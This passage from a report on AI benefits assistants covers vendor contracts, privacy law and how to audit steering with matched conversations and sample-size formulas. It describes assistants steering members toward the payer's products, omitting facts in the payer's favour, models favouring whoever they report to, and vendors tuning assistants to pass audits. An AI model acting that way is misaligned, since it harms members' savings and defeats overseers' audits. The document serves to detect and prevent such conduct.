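A contract mainly protects the organisation that signs it. Under English law, the parties can let outsiders, such as members, enforce a term, but commercial contracts often exclude this right. Members may not know what the vendor promised. Jo Fellowes, who chairs the SPP's administration committee, told CFI.co that trustees' assurance records on AI would probably stay private to protect commercial confidentiality, security and members' data. Those reasons hardly apply to the specification itself. If the plan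 published it, members could recognise an answer that broke the rules and complain.

When an employer builds the assistant itself, as Ford did with PensionsChat, the trustees may have no vendor to contract with and would need a written agreement with the employer instead.

### Payment terms

A flat fee is the simplest way to stop a vendor from earning more when members make a particular choice. A plan with 10,000 members might pay $6 per member per year, or $60,000 annually. The contract should also ban referral pay in any form, including commissions, discounts, free software and customer leads. The ban has to cover affiliates and should also cover bonuses for the vendor's staff. A product manager with a rollover target can influence the assistant's prompt, as TIAA's managers influenced its advisers.

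Performance targets can recreate the conflict. Suppose the plan received 20,000 calls last year and offers the vendor $5 for each call the assistant eliminates. Halving the calls would earn the vendor an extra $50,000, nearly as much as its whole fee. The vendor could reduce calls by improving the assistant's answers, but hiding the phone number would also reduce them and would cost less.

The plan could reward the vendor for correct answers, as judged by an outside reviewer who checks a sample, and for short waits when members want to speak to a person. It should not reward the vendor for retaining assets, opening health savings accounts or getting members to accept lump sums. Some of these outcomes may be good for many members, but rewarding them gives the vendor a reason to pursue them with every member.

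A flat fee creates a milder conflict. The vendor keeps whatever it doesn't spend, so it profits from a cheaper model, shorter answers and out-of-date documents. The doctor-owned HMO in *Pegram* had the same incentive. A flat-fee contract therefore needs minimum standards for accuracy and service.

The vendor's fee also doesn't change what the sponsor gains. An employer that offers to buy out members' pensions saves the same amount however it pays for the assistant, so for buyout offers the reviewer's control over the instructions matters more than the payment terms.

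### The system prompt

The prompt has to turn the specification into instructions that a model follows reliably. Exact rules worked much better than general ones in the flight-booking experiments, so a plan should use specific instructions rather than rely on "Put the member first." For example, the prompt could include, "When a member mentions leaving their job, list all four options with their yearly costs before discussing any of them."

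A deployer can divide the prompt into a part that only the reviewer may change and a part for matters such as tone and opening hours. This division isn't secure by itself, because the model uses both parts. If someone adds "Mention our managed account first" to the second part, the model may follow it, since developers' rules generally allow such promotion.

It is safer to keep such an instruction from reaching the model. The software that publishes the prompt can reject any version the reviewer hasn't approved. Clause 6 of the specification can then serve only as a backup, because a model may not recognise that a harmless-looking instruction conflicts with the member's interests.

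For a few irreversible decisions, the deployer can avoid relying on the model's wording. When a member asks about a lump-sum offer, the system could display a fixed comparison prepared by an independent actuary and let the model answer questions about it. The model could still explain the comparison misleadingly, but the member would see the correct figures.

### The source documents

The assistant can describe only what is in its documents, so the plan should give the vendor a list of the documents it must include. For the woman who is leaving, these would include the rules on staying in the plan, the fees for each option and the dates when employer contributions become hers.

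Every document needs a named owner and a date for its next review. The vendor should also record who wrote it, so that the assistant doesn't present a sales brochure as a neutral guide. If a required document is missing or out of date, the assistant should tell the member what it can't answer. Outside tools, such as comparison services, need similar checks.

Even if the collection is complete, the answer may not be, because the search step may retrieve the page about managed accounts and miss the one about staying in the plan. This is especially likely if the member uses words that appear only on the managed accounts page. For questions about leaving a job, the system could always retrieve both pages.

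### What an employer could learn

The woman's question, "I'm leaving in March. What should I do with my 401(k)?", reveals a resignation she hasn't announced yet. If her manager sees it, she could lose a promotion, a bonus or her job before the $4,000 becomes hers.

Other questions are just as revealing. "When can I add a baby to my health plan?" suggests a pregnancy, and "Does the plan cover dialysis?" suggests kidney disease. A manager who sees "How much would I get if I retired at 62?" might stop training the employee who asked. The guesses may also be wrong, since the person on dialysis could be the employee's father, and the 58-year-old asking about retirement may only be curious.

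American law forbids employers to punish workers for being pregnant, and ERISA forbids firing members to stop them from gaining benefits. But an employee would have to prove why her manager acted, and she may never find out that anyone read her question. Members who suspect their employer reads their questions may also stop asking, which would make the assistant useless for the questions that matter most to them.

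An employer could still use statistics, such as those in the reports Raymond James offers employers, to improve its benefits. But removing names isn't enough to keep employees anonymous. Suppose a vendor also hides any total below 10. Its report for the whole company shows that 14 employees asked about maternity cover, and its report for every office except Denver shows 13. Both totals are allowed, but subtracting one from the other reveals that someone in Denver asked. If only six people work there, their manager may guess who it was.

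The vendor can reduce this risk by rounding totals, reporting quarterly rather than weekly, and refusing overlapping reports. It should count people rather than questions, because one worried employee may ask about the same illness 12 times. It also has to watch for high totals, because if all 15 members of a team asked about leaving, the employer would know that each of them did.

### American health-privacy rules

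In the United States, federal privacy rules bar a health plan from giving members' protected health information to its sponsor "for the purpose of employment-related actions or decisions" or for use in the sponsor's other benefit plans. The prohibition is in 45 CFR 164.504(f), issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), and Bricker's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces part of that section.

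A plan may disclose to its sponsor who has joined or left, as myctrl.tools' *§ 164.504(f)(1)(iii)* sets out. It may also provide claims summaries without names so that the sponsor can get insurance quotes or change the plan. To get identifiable information for running the plan, the sponsor must first amend the plan documents, certify that it will obey the limits, and specify which employees will have access. The plan can then share the information without members' consent. HHS, the US health department, gives the example of information that a sponsor needs to claim a government subsidy for retirees' medicines.

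Businessolver advertises live access to chat transcripts to its employer clients. Any employer with such access would have to follow these rules when members discuss their health plan. A few benefits staff might read a transcript to resolve a complaint, but a line manager couldn't read it to decide whom to promote.

HIPAA's rules protect information that the health plan or its vendor holds, so the same fact can lose protection when a member asks about it elsewhere. The question "Does my plan cover a caesarean?" is probably protected if the health plan's assistant receives it, but "How much parental leave do I get?" probably isn't, because leave is usually the employer's own policy. The same assistant may answer both. HIPAA also exempts plans with fewer than 50 members that the employer runs itself, although people are easiest to identify in small workplaces. A contract can avoid the need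 to sort conversations by applying the strict rule to all of them.

### *Harmon v. Shell* and retirement data

Retirement plans have no equivalent federal privacy rule, and members have tried to use ERISA instead. In January 2020, members of Shell's 401(k) plan sued Shell and the plan's recordkeeper, Fidelity. Fidelity held the members' names, contact details, Social Security numbers, ages and account balances, according to Faegre Drinker's *ERISA Litigation Roundup* (2021). The members alleged that Fidelity's affiliates used such data to sell them products outside the plan, including individual retirement accounts, credit cards and life insurance, PLANSPONSOR reported.

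The members argued that their data was a plan asset under Fidelity's control, which would make Fidelity a fiduciary that had used plan property for its own profit. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, Judge Brown rejected this argument in March 2021 and dismissed the claims against Fidelity. Bloomberg Law's *Fidelity Escapes Claims Over Use of Workers’ 401(k) Plan Data* (2021) noted that a broader definition of plan assets could have exposed many more people to lawsuits. In a separate order, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2021) dismissed three counts against Shell for the same reason but let four others continue.

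Another federal court had reached a similar conclusion in 2018 in a case about Northwestern University's plans, and an appeals court upheld it in 2020. The Supreme Court overturned the 2020 judgment in *Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022) because of how the appeals court had handled complaints about investments and fees, but it didn't discuss members' data.

*Harmon* is a trial court decision, so other courts don't have to follow it. But a plan would be unwise to assume that ERISA already stops a recordkeeper from using chat logs to find customers. Someone who asks about leaving in March is an ideal sales prospect, and the recordkeeper can learn more from her question than from her balance.

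The ruling doesn't prevent a plan from banning such use in its contract. Vanderbilt University agreed to such a ban when it settled a lawsuit over its retirement plans in 2019. It had to stop its recordkeeper from using members' information to sell products unrelated to the plan, unless the member asked about them first. A contract for an assistant should specify that replying "yes" when the assistant offers to tell a member more doesn't count as asking.

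### British data-protection duties

British trustees have clearer duties. Addleshaw Goddard explains that they are data controllers, who decide why and how a scheme uses personal data, and that they remain responsible when an administrator handles it for them. Data-protection law requires them to have a lawful reason for each use, collect no more data than they need, and tell members how they use it. Health information has extra protection. Members can generally ask for a copy of the data a scheme holds about them, including their chats with the assistant.

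An employer is usually a separate organisation from the trustees, so the trustees can't share members' questions with it just because it pays for the scheme. But if the employer runs the assistant, it already holds the conversations, so the trustees and the employer would have to agree which staff may read them.

The SPP wants trustees to ask vendors whether they use members' data to improve the underlying language model or only to produce answers. It also wants contracts to bar vendors from putting confidential data into public or shared models without the trustees' express permission. Burness Paull advises trustees to check that any provider planning to make automated decisions about members has assessed the risks to those members' data.

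These protections regulate personal data but don't require loyalty to the member. A recordkeeper might explain its use of data clearly, obtain consent and protect the data well, and still use it to sell a member an expensive account.

### Who should see the logs

Somebody has to read conversations to find mistakes, and members may need a transcript to prove what the assistant told them. In the United States, a member may have up to six years to sue over a breach of fiduciary duty, so deleting everything after a month would protect privacy at the cost of evidence. The plan can keep the logs and restrict who sees them:

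| Person | What they should see |
|---|---|
| Member | Their own full conversations |
| Benefits staff handling a query | The relevant conversation, if the member agrees |
| Independent reviewer or auditor | A sample without names, and full records when investigating a complaint |
| Trustees or plan committee | Error rates, complaints and changes to the assistant |
| Employer | Rounded quarterly totals for large groups |
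| Vendor's engineers | Examples without names, only to fix faults |
| Sales staff and advisers | Nothing, unless the member asks them to get in touch |

Software can remove names and account numbers fairly easily, but a message like "I'm the only pilot on maternity leave" identifies the writer without either. Someone should check samples for such details before the engineers receive them.

The assistant's access to records needs limits too. It needs the woman's leaving date and the date her employer's contributions become hers, but it may not need information about her wealth. In the flight experiments, models recommended the sponsored flight more often to wealthier users. The system could insert the dollar figures after the model has written its reply, so her balance couldn't influence the wording. This wouldn't help if she mentioned the balance herself.

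### Handover to a person

When the assistant refers a member to someone, that person's incentives matter as much as the assistant's. If the member reaches an adviser with a sales target for managed accounts, even a carefully written prompt will have done very little to protect them. The contract should require referrals to go to someone with no stake in the member's decision. The assistant should tell the member who pays that person and ask their permission before sharing the conversation.

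The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, has proposed a useful standard for human involvement in automated decisions. According to CFI.co, the ICO's draft guidance requires reviewers to understand the system and its limits and have the information and authority to reach a different conclusion. They must review every decision while it can still change, so spot checks aren't enough. The draft covers only decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as stopping someone's pension, so most chatbot answers fall outside it.

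A plan could still apply the same standard to handovers. A call-centre worker who reads from the assistant's script can't correct its mistakes, and an appointment in April doesn't help someone who has to decide in March. Fellowes, asked whether current pensions industry practice would satisfy the ICO's criteria, said that trustees hadn't yet challenged administrators and advisers enough to know.

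Foley & Lardner suggests that plan committees ask whether individual members can opt out of AI altogether. Members who opt out should get the same information from a person, as quickly and at no extra cost. Otherwise, members who can't wait or pay extra would have to use the assistant.

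## How can its allegiance be audited?

A single conversation rarely proves that an assistant has steered a member, because the advice it gave, such as a rollover, may be good for that member. An auditor can learn more by asking the assistant the same questions many times and checking whether its answers change when the payer has something to gain.

### Measuring steering

Suppose p₁ is the share of conversations in which the assistant recommends the payer's favoured option when the payer gains from it, and p₀ is the share when the payer gains nothing and everything else stays the same. Then:

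steering = p₁ − p₀

If an assistant recommends a rollover in 31% of conversations when the recordkeeper earns more from it and 22% when it doesn't, the difference of 9 percentage points is the amount of steering. An auditor can measure this without deciding which members should move their savings.

In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) used a similar design to test whether models favour whoever they report to. They asked eight models to recommend how much a fictional company should spend on projects such as research, and told them to be objective. Two sentences in the system prompt determined whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside audit firm. A separate document showed that the chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In half of the 5,757 trials, the company was about to miss this target by $30,000.

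When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive cut an extra 8.1% of the project's budget, on average, compared with 4.3% for models reporting to the audit firm. This difference of 3.8 points is statistically weak, but the difference was 4.2 points, and statistically clearer, when models reporting to the board and the audit firm were combined for the comparison. The effect disappeared when the models advised on an equipment purchase that couldn't affect the bonus.

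Nobody had asked these models to help the chief executive get a bonus. An auditor of a benefits assistant therefore can't just search the system prompt for sales instructions, because a document that mentions what the payer earns may also influence the model.

### Setting up matched conversations

The auditor begins by listing the decisions in which the payer has a stake and noting which option the payer gains most from. A recordkeeper might have a stake in rollovers and the choice of funds, and an employer in lump-sum offers and health plans. The auditor should also test a decision in which the payer has no stake, such as how to split savings between two outside funds with the same fee. If the assistant steers members there too, something other than the incentive has probably changed.

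Next, the auditor writes profiles of imaginary members, with an age, a balance, a family situation and a message to the assistant. Messages written by real people are best, because researchers tend to include relevant facts that members would leave out. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice. An auditor could do the same with a plan's members, or adapt questions from its logs after removing personal details.

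The auditor then needs two copies of the assistant:

- **With the incentive.** The assistant works exactly as members find it, and the recordkeeper earns more from its managed account than from the plan.
- **Without the incentive.** An unconnected firm offers the same account at the same fee, and the recordkeeper earns nothing extra from it. The auditor also removes any instruction or document whose only purpose is to sell the account.

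Removing the sales material is essential because if both copies contained the line "Describe the managed account first", both might favour the account equally, and measured steering would be close to zero. Another copy that keeps this line but changes who owns the account can show how much of the effect comes from the deployer's instructions and how much from the model.

The auditor runs each profile through both copies, starting a new conversation each time and giving the same follow-up replies. They should mix conversations with the two copies in random order over the same few days, in case the developer updates the model partway through.

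### Scoring the answers

An auditor has to decide what counts as a recommendation. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) offers a sensible rule that a generic caveat alone doesn't stop a reply from counting as an endorsement. Under this rule, "The managed account is a great fit, but consider speaking to an adviser" would count as recommending a rollover.

The auditor should record whether the assistant disclosed the conflict separately from whether it acted on it. An assistant can do both, and disclosure shouldn't cancel out a biased recommendation. *Value Leakage* (2026), which tested career advice that could involve the model's own maker, makes the same distinction in its scoring rules.

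The people scoring the answers shouldn't know which copy produced them. At least two people should score some of the same conversations, so the auditor can see how often they disagree.

### How many conversations?

Even an unbiased assistant would give slightly different results in two batches of conversations. With n conversations in each arm (each version of the assistant), the 95% interval for steering is:

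(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

With 400 conversations per arm and rates of 31% and 22%, this gives:

0.09 ± 1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69/400 + 0.22 × 0.78/400) = 0.09 ± 0.061

The interval runs from about 3 to 15 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the interval is too wide to show whether the steering is mild or severe.

Smaller effects need far more conversations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs roughly this many in each arm:

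n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / (p₁ − p₀)²

| Rollover recommended, without and with the incentive | Steering | Conversations per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 22% and 31% | 9 points | 370 |
| 22% and 27% | 5 points | 1,160 |
| 22% and 24% | 2 points | 6,900 |
| 22% and 23% | 1 point | 27,400 |

Software such as *evalci* (2026) can do this calculation. Detecting a 2-point effect takes almost 14,000 conversations in total, and an audit with 400 per arm would usually miss it. If both arms of that smaller audit came out at 22%, the confidence interval for the difference would extend almost 6 points either way. A vendor shouldn't be able to pass just because a small audit found no significant difference. The plan should set a limit in advance, such as 3 points, and require the top of the interval to fall below it.

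These formulas assume that the conversations are independent. If the auditor runs 40 profiles ten times each, the ten conversations from one profile will tend to be alike, so the 400 conversations contain less information than 400 independent ones would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that accounting for such groups can more than triple the margin of error. If it doubled here, the interval would run from −3 to 21 points, and the auditor couldn't rule out zero.

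Using 400 different profiles, each once in both arms, narrows the interval. Members with good reasons to move their savings will often get the recommendation in both arms, so comparing each profile with itself removes some of the variation between members. With a correlation of 0.5 between the arms, Miller's formula gives an interval of about 5 to 13 points.

The auditor also has to allow for the number of comparisons. An audit that tests 20 decisions at the 5% level will, on average, flag about one for steering even if the assistant is loyal. *evalci* includes standard corrections for this.

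### From percentages to dollars

Members may not follow the advice they get, so a 9-point difference in recommendations doesn't mean that 9% more members will move their savings. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 400 South Korean employees with workplace pension accounts divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Each person then saw one of two AI recommendations, one riskier than the other, and could revise their choice. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to people's final portfolios. Adding a short explanation to the advice made no detectable difference.

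If N members a year ask about a decision, a is the share of the difference in advice that they act on, and L is the average loss for a member who follows the biased advice, then:

money lost = N × steering × a × L

Suppose 1,000 members with $200,000 each ask what to do with their savings when they leave. With 9 points of steering, 90 more get a rollover recommendation, and about 33 of those act on it if a is 0.37. Over 20 years, the managed account's higher fee would cost each of the 33 about $71,000, or $2.4 million in total. Across the 3-to-15-point interval, the total ranges from roughly $0.8 million to $4 million.

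This estimate is rough because Choi's participants could partly follow the advice by moving a few percent of a portfolio, while a rollover is usually all or nothing. The estimate also assumes that the managed account earns no more before fees than the plan does.

The auditor should calculate the cost separately for small and large balances. If half the members had $20,000 and half had $400,000, steering everyone by 9 points would cost them about $2.5 million. Steering those with small balances by 2 points and those with large balances by 16 would also average 9 points, but would cost about $4.2 million.

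### When another model does the scoring

Few plans would pay people to read 14,000 conversations, so an auditor will probably use a second language model as a judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains how a judge's mistakes distort the results. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real recommendations it flags, and its specificity is the share of other replies it does not flag. The table applies Fiedler's formula to the rollover example.

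| Judge | Reported rate with the incentive | Reported rate without it | Apparent steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 31.0% | 22.0% | 9.0 points |
| 90% sensitivity and specificity in both arms | 34.8% | 27.6% | 7.2 points |
| The same, but only 60% sensitivity with the incentive | 25.5% | 27.6% | −2.1 points |

The judge in the last row makes a disloyal assistant look slightly better than a loyal one. This could happen if the sales instructions made the assistant's recommendations subtler, so the judge missed more of them.

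If the auditor knows how often the judge is wrong, a standard correction can recover the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating these error rates from a sample that the judge and human raters have both scored, and widening the interval to allow for uncertainty in that sample. For a steering audit, people should score a sample from each arm. Fiedler shows that applying one model's error rates to another can produce a difference with the wrong sign and high reported confidence.

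A correction can't fix software faults like the ones Maier and colleagues found in their own flight-booking tests. They recommend publishing the working code as well as the method. Another auditor could then rerun the test and look for similar faults.

### Facts the assistant leaves out

If neither copy of the assistant mentions that a member can stay in the plan, measured steering may be zero even though every member gets an incomplete answer. So before the conversations begin, the auditor also needs to write a checklist of the facts each member should hear.

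*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) uses such lists to test whether models give people what they need. In one test question, a 60-year-old with $40,000 in retirement savings asks, "Am I on track?" A good reply must clearly say that this is far below the usual benchmarks, estimate the gap and suggest specific steps. A reassuring remark that everyone's retirement is different doesn't pass.

Specialists should write the lists, because a missing fact is hard to notice without knowing the subject. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), lawyers specialising in immigration, foreclosure and personal injury reviewed chatbots' legal advice. They found that the advice gave users an incomplete picture of their options and the risks, and that some accurate descriptions of the law were still poor advice.

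For the 52-year-old leaving her job in March, the list would include the $4,000 she would gain by staying until 10 April. The auditor could put that date in her records and check whether the assistant mentions it without being asked.

The pattern of an assistant's omissions matters as well as their number. Random omissions show carelessness, but an assistant that mentions the managed account's advantages in 95% of conversations and the plan's lower fee in 40% is omitting facts in the payer's favour.

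### Bias that was there all along

A language model can prefer a product even when nobody pays it to. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that seven models, all now old, kept recommending a few products, such as Apple shares and Vanguard funds. If the recordkeeper is also a famous fund company, the model may favour that company's products in both arms of the test. Swapping the firms' names at random can reveal this.

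Models can also differ in their default level of investment risk. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that, with no client specified, Llama was fairly cautious, while GPT was moderately aggressive and varied the most. A recordkeeper that earns more from share funds could benefit from choosing a model with a higher default, even if the prompt is neutral.

To catch a bias that affects both arms, the auditor can give the same profiles to several human advisers who have no stake in the decision and can't see the assistant's answers. If the advisers recommend a rollover for 10% of the profiles and the assistant recommends one for 22% even without the incentive, the vendor should have to explain the gap, though there may be a good reason for it. Advisers will disagree, so the auditor should compare the assistant with the full range of their answers rather than with one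 person's opinion.

The matched conversations also can't detect a conflict of interest in the investment menu, because both copies offer the same funds. An assistant could choose fairly among 20 funds, six of which are expensive products that the recordkeeper should have removed. The auditor would need to compare the menu with similar funds elsewhere. The auditor would also need to check whether weak in-house funds stay on the menu longer than weak outside ones, as Pool and colleagues did.

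### Consistency and personal fit

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an AI adviser gives the same person similar advice on different days. It used 800 real American households that had answered a question about their willingness to take financial risk in 2007 and again in 2009. In the full panel, 41% of households changed their answer. The researchers gave seven recent models each household's details twice, changing only the answer about risk.

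The recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. For households whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points. Repeating an identical request moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so most of the instability came from the change in the household's answer. Telling the models to act in the client's best interest made little difference.

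Some of these changes were reasonable, since the 2008 financial crisis may have changed how people felt about risk. But people also answer differently because of their mood or the wording of a question. Warning the models that the answer was unreliable made most of them steadier, but they then told people who refused to take any risk to put an average of 22% of their savings in stocks, up from 4%.

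When a client's new answer differed from the old one, having the adviser ask whether the change was deliberate worked much better. If the client said it was a mistake, the unwanted change in advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still responded fully to changes that the client confirmed. The clients' replies were scripted and very clear, so real conversations may not go as well.

The study matters for an audit of steering, though it doesn't measure loyalty or harm to clients. If the woman with $200,000 says she is cautious in one arm and moderately cautious in the other, that alone could change the advice by more than the payer's incentive does, so the auditor must keep her answers identical. A payer could also exploit this sensitivity by wording its risk questions to encourage answers that lead to its own funds.

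In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether models use everything a client tells them. They created 1,000 imaginary clients and asked four of OpenAI's GPT models to build each one a portfolio from 20 products. They then fitted a simpler statistical model to the results to see which facts best predicted the recommendations.

In most of the models, the client's stated tolerance for risk accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, while income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4, the most capable model in the test, used a wider range of facts. Letting the models search the web made their portfolios more diversified, but three of the four then gave different clients more similar advice.

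Ross and Lo's method assumes only that good advice should depend on more than one fact, so it doesn't require a correct portfolio for each client. A plan could use it to check whether an assistant that asks about a member's health and debts takes the answers into account. But advice can fit a member poorly without being disloyal, and an assistant could tailor its advice very closely in order to sell more.

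### Differences between members

An average can hide steering that affects only some members. In tests of GPT-5.2, Choukhmane and colleagues found that the model recommended larger stock holdings in response to men's requests than to women's. To find out why, they added labels such as "I am a man" to messages that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the gap in recommended stock funds came from what men and women wrote, and one-third from the label alone. When they simulated people following the advice for life, average wealth at 60 differed by about 4% to 6% between groups defined by gender, financial literacy or experience with AI.

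An auditor can use the same method to test whether steering depends on a member's age, sex or balance, by changing only that stated detail and measuring steering for each version. Bakshi and colleagues found that the advice moved by 20 points on average for households under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over, so age is an obvious detail to test first. Detecting a difference in steering between two equal-sized groups takes about four times as many conversations as detecting overall steering of the same size, so the auditor should choose the most important groups in advance.

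### Long conversations

An assistant may begin with a fair comparison and gradually start pushing one option. A member who says "I'm not sure" four times gives it four more chances to recommend the managed account. The auditor should run some conversations with a hesitant member for 20 messages or more and score them for steering at several points. If steering rises from 2 points after the first reply to 12 after the tenth, a test of single answers would miss most of it.

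*ShiJianBench* (2026) tests investment advisers over long dialogues. An adviser that uses coercive marketing fails the benchmark's compliance check, however accurate the rest of its advice is. The same rule is sensible for benefits assistants, because one threatening remark about a deadline can undo the effect of several balanced replies.

### Mystery shoppers and human advisers

Researchers have audited human advisers in a similar way. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained actors with different investment portfolios to financial advisers. Some portfolios contained mistakes that advisers could profit from, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others went against the advisers' interests because they held a lot of shares in the client's employer or consisted of low-cost index funds.

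*Middle Class Economics Forum* (Schoar, 2015), a statement to a congressional forum, describes more than 250 visits in and around Boston in which shoppers asked how to invest retirement savings held outside a 401(k). Half the shoppers were in their thirties and half in their early fifties. In half the visits, the shopper expressed a mistaken belief about investing.

On average, the advisers failed to correct these mistakes, and they seemed to encourage the ones that helped them sell expensive products. They strongly pushed actively managed funds in 50% of the visits and encouraged index funds in only 7.5%. They told even clients with cheap, well-diversified portfolios to move to funds with higher fees. When advisers mentioned fees, they usually played them down.

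Advisers with a fiduciary duty gave better and less biased advice than brokers, which suggests the duty may help. But the researchers couldn't assign duties or pay to advisers at random, and people who choose to become fiduciaries may differ from those who become brokers. An auditor of an AI assistant can avoid this problem by running the same assistant with and without the incentive.

Mystery shopping is still useful for software, because the copy that the vendor gives the auditor may differ from the one members use. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests. An auditor can check for a similar discrepancy by opening ordinary-looking test accounts on the live website and comparing the answers with those from the audit copy. The benefits department would need to know about these accounts so that staff don't process them as real enrolments.

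### Evidence from real members

Test profiles can't cover every situation, so the auditor should also read a random sample of real conversations, with names removed. The auditor must choose the sample and should include extra conversations about rollovers, refused claims and other decisions where the payer's and member's interests conflict. If 300 randomly chosen conversations contain no serious breach, the true rate is probably below 1%. In a plan with 20,000 conversations a year, that could still mean up to 200 serious breaches.

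Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to test, and one good complaint may uncover a faulty document. But a low number of complaints proves little, since a member who never heard about an option won't complain that the assistant left it out.

The best evidence of harm is what members do after using the assistant. A plan could record how many people who ask about leaving a job move their savings to the recordkeeper, what they pay in fees a year later and how many regret the move. It could also check whether members with refused claims were less likely to appeal if they had asked the assistant.

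Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because people already planning a rollover have more reason to ask the assistant about one. The plan could avoid this by introducing the assistant in stages and choosing at random who gets it first. If 12% of the first group move their savings to the recordkeeper within six months, compared with 8% of those still waiting, the assistant probably caused the difference. Whether this hurt members depends on the fees they paid and what they got in return.

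### Who appoints the auditor, and what can they see?

If the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the vendor in the hope of getting more work. The trustees or plan committee should appoint the auditor instead, for a fixed fee and term. The auditor shouldn't sell anything else to the vendor or the sponsor. For decisions in which the sponsor has a stake, such as a lump-sum offer, member-elected trustees or an independent fiduciary should choose the auditor. The reviewer who approved the assistant's instructions can't be the auditor, because they would be checking their own work.

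The auditor needs the full system prompt, every earlier version of it, the source documents, the outside tools and a record of which passages the assistant retrieved for each answer. They should also see why people made each change, since those reasons were the key evidence in the Schwab and Ally cases.

Vendors may object that their prompts are trade secrets. A confidentiality agreement can protect the prompts, provided it lets the auditor tell the plan about any steering. An auditor without access to the prompts could still test the live assistant from outside, but couldn't test it with the incentive removed and would have trouble explaining what caused a bias.

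### Retesting without teaching to the test

An audit shows only how the assistant behaved on the day of the test. When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight experiment, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, while the original results implied about 71%. They think OpenAI had most likely changed the model without changing its name. If so, that change helped users, but a later one might not.

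The yearly audit and recertification that the computer-model exemption requires are a useful minimum. A plan could also run a shorter test before any change to the model, prompt, documents, menu or payer's fees reaches members. The vendor should keep the same version of the model between tests, if the model's developer allows this. The shorter test would catch only large changes, so the plan would still need the full audit every year.

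Running the conversations needn't cost much. Bakshi and colleagues made 47,264 requests in their main audit and its checks for about $98. At that price, the 14,000 requests needed to detect a 2-point effect would cost about $30. Conversations with a benefits assistant would cost more because they are longer and involve plan documents. Most of the budget would probably go to the specialists who write the checklists and score the samples.

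A vendor that knows the questions can make the assistant answer them well without improving its other answers. The auditor should publish the method but keep the profiles secret, replace some of them each year and reword the others. If the assistant does much better on old questions than on new ones, the vendor has probably tuned it to the test. The vendor's employees should not help write the questions.

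### What members should hear

An "independently audited" badge could make members trust the assistant more than the results justify. A short statement of the results beside the relevant answer would be more useful, such as "In this year's test, the assistant suggested our managed account to 31 in 100 people when we earned more from it, and to 22 in 100 when we didn't."

Even disclosure may not help much. Schoar notes that Germany made advisers explain how they were paid at the start of each meeting, with no noticeable effect, because it is easy to overwhelm customers with information. The plan itself should therefore respond to a bad audit result by switching off recommendations on the affected decision until the vendor fixes the problem and passes a new test.

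The plan should use the conversation records to find members who have already received biased advice, tell each of them what was wrong with the answer they got, and offer them a free meeting with an independent adviser. A member who moved $200,000 last month may still be able to move it back, but one who accepted a lump sum usually can't reverse the decision, so the plan would have to consider compensation.
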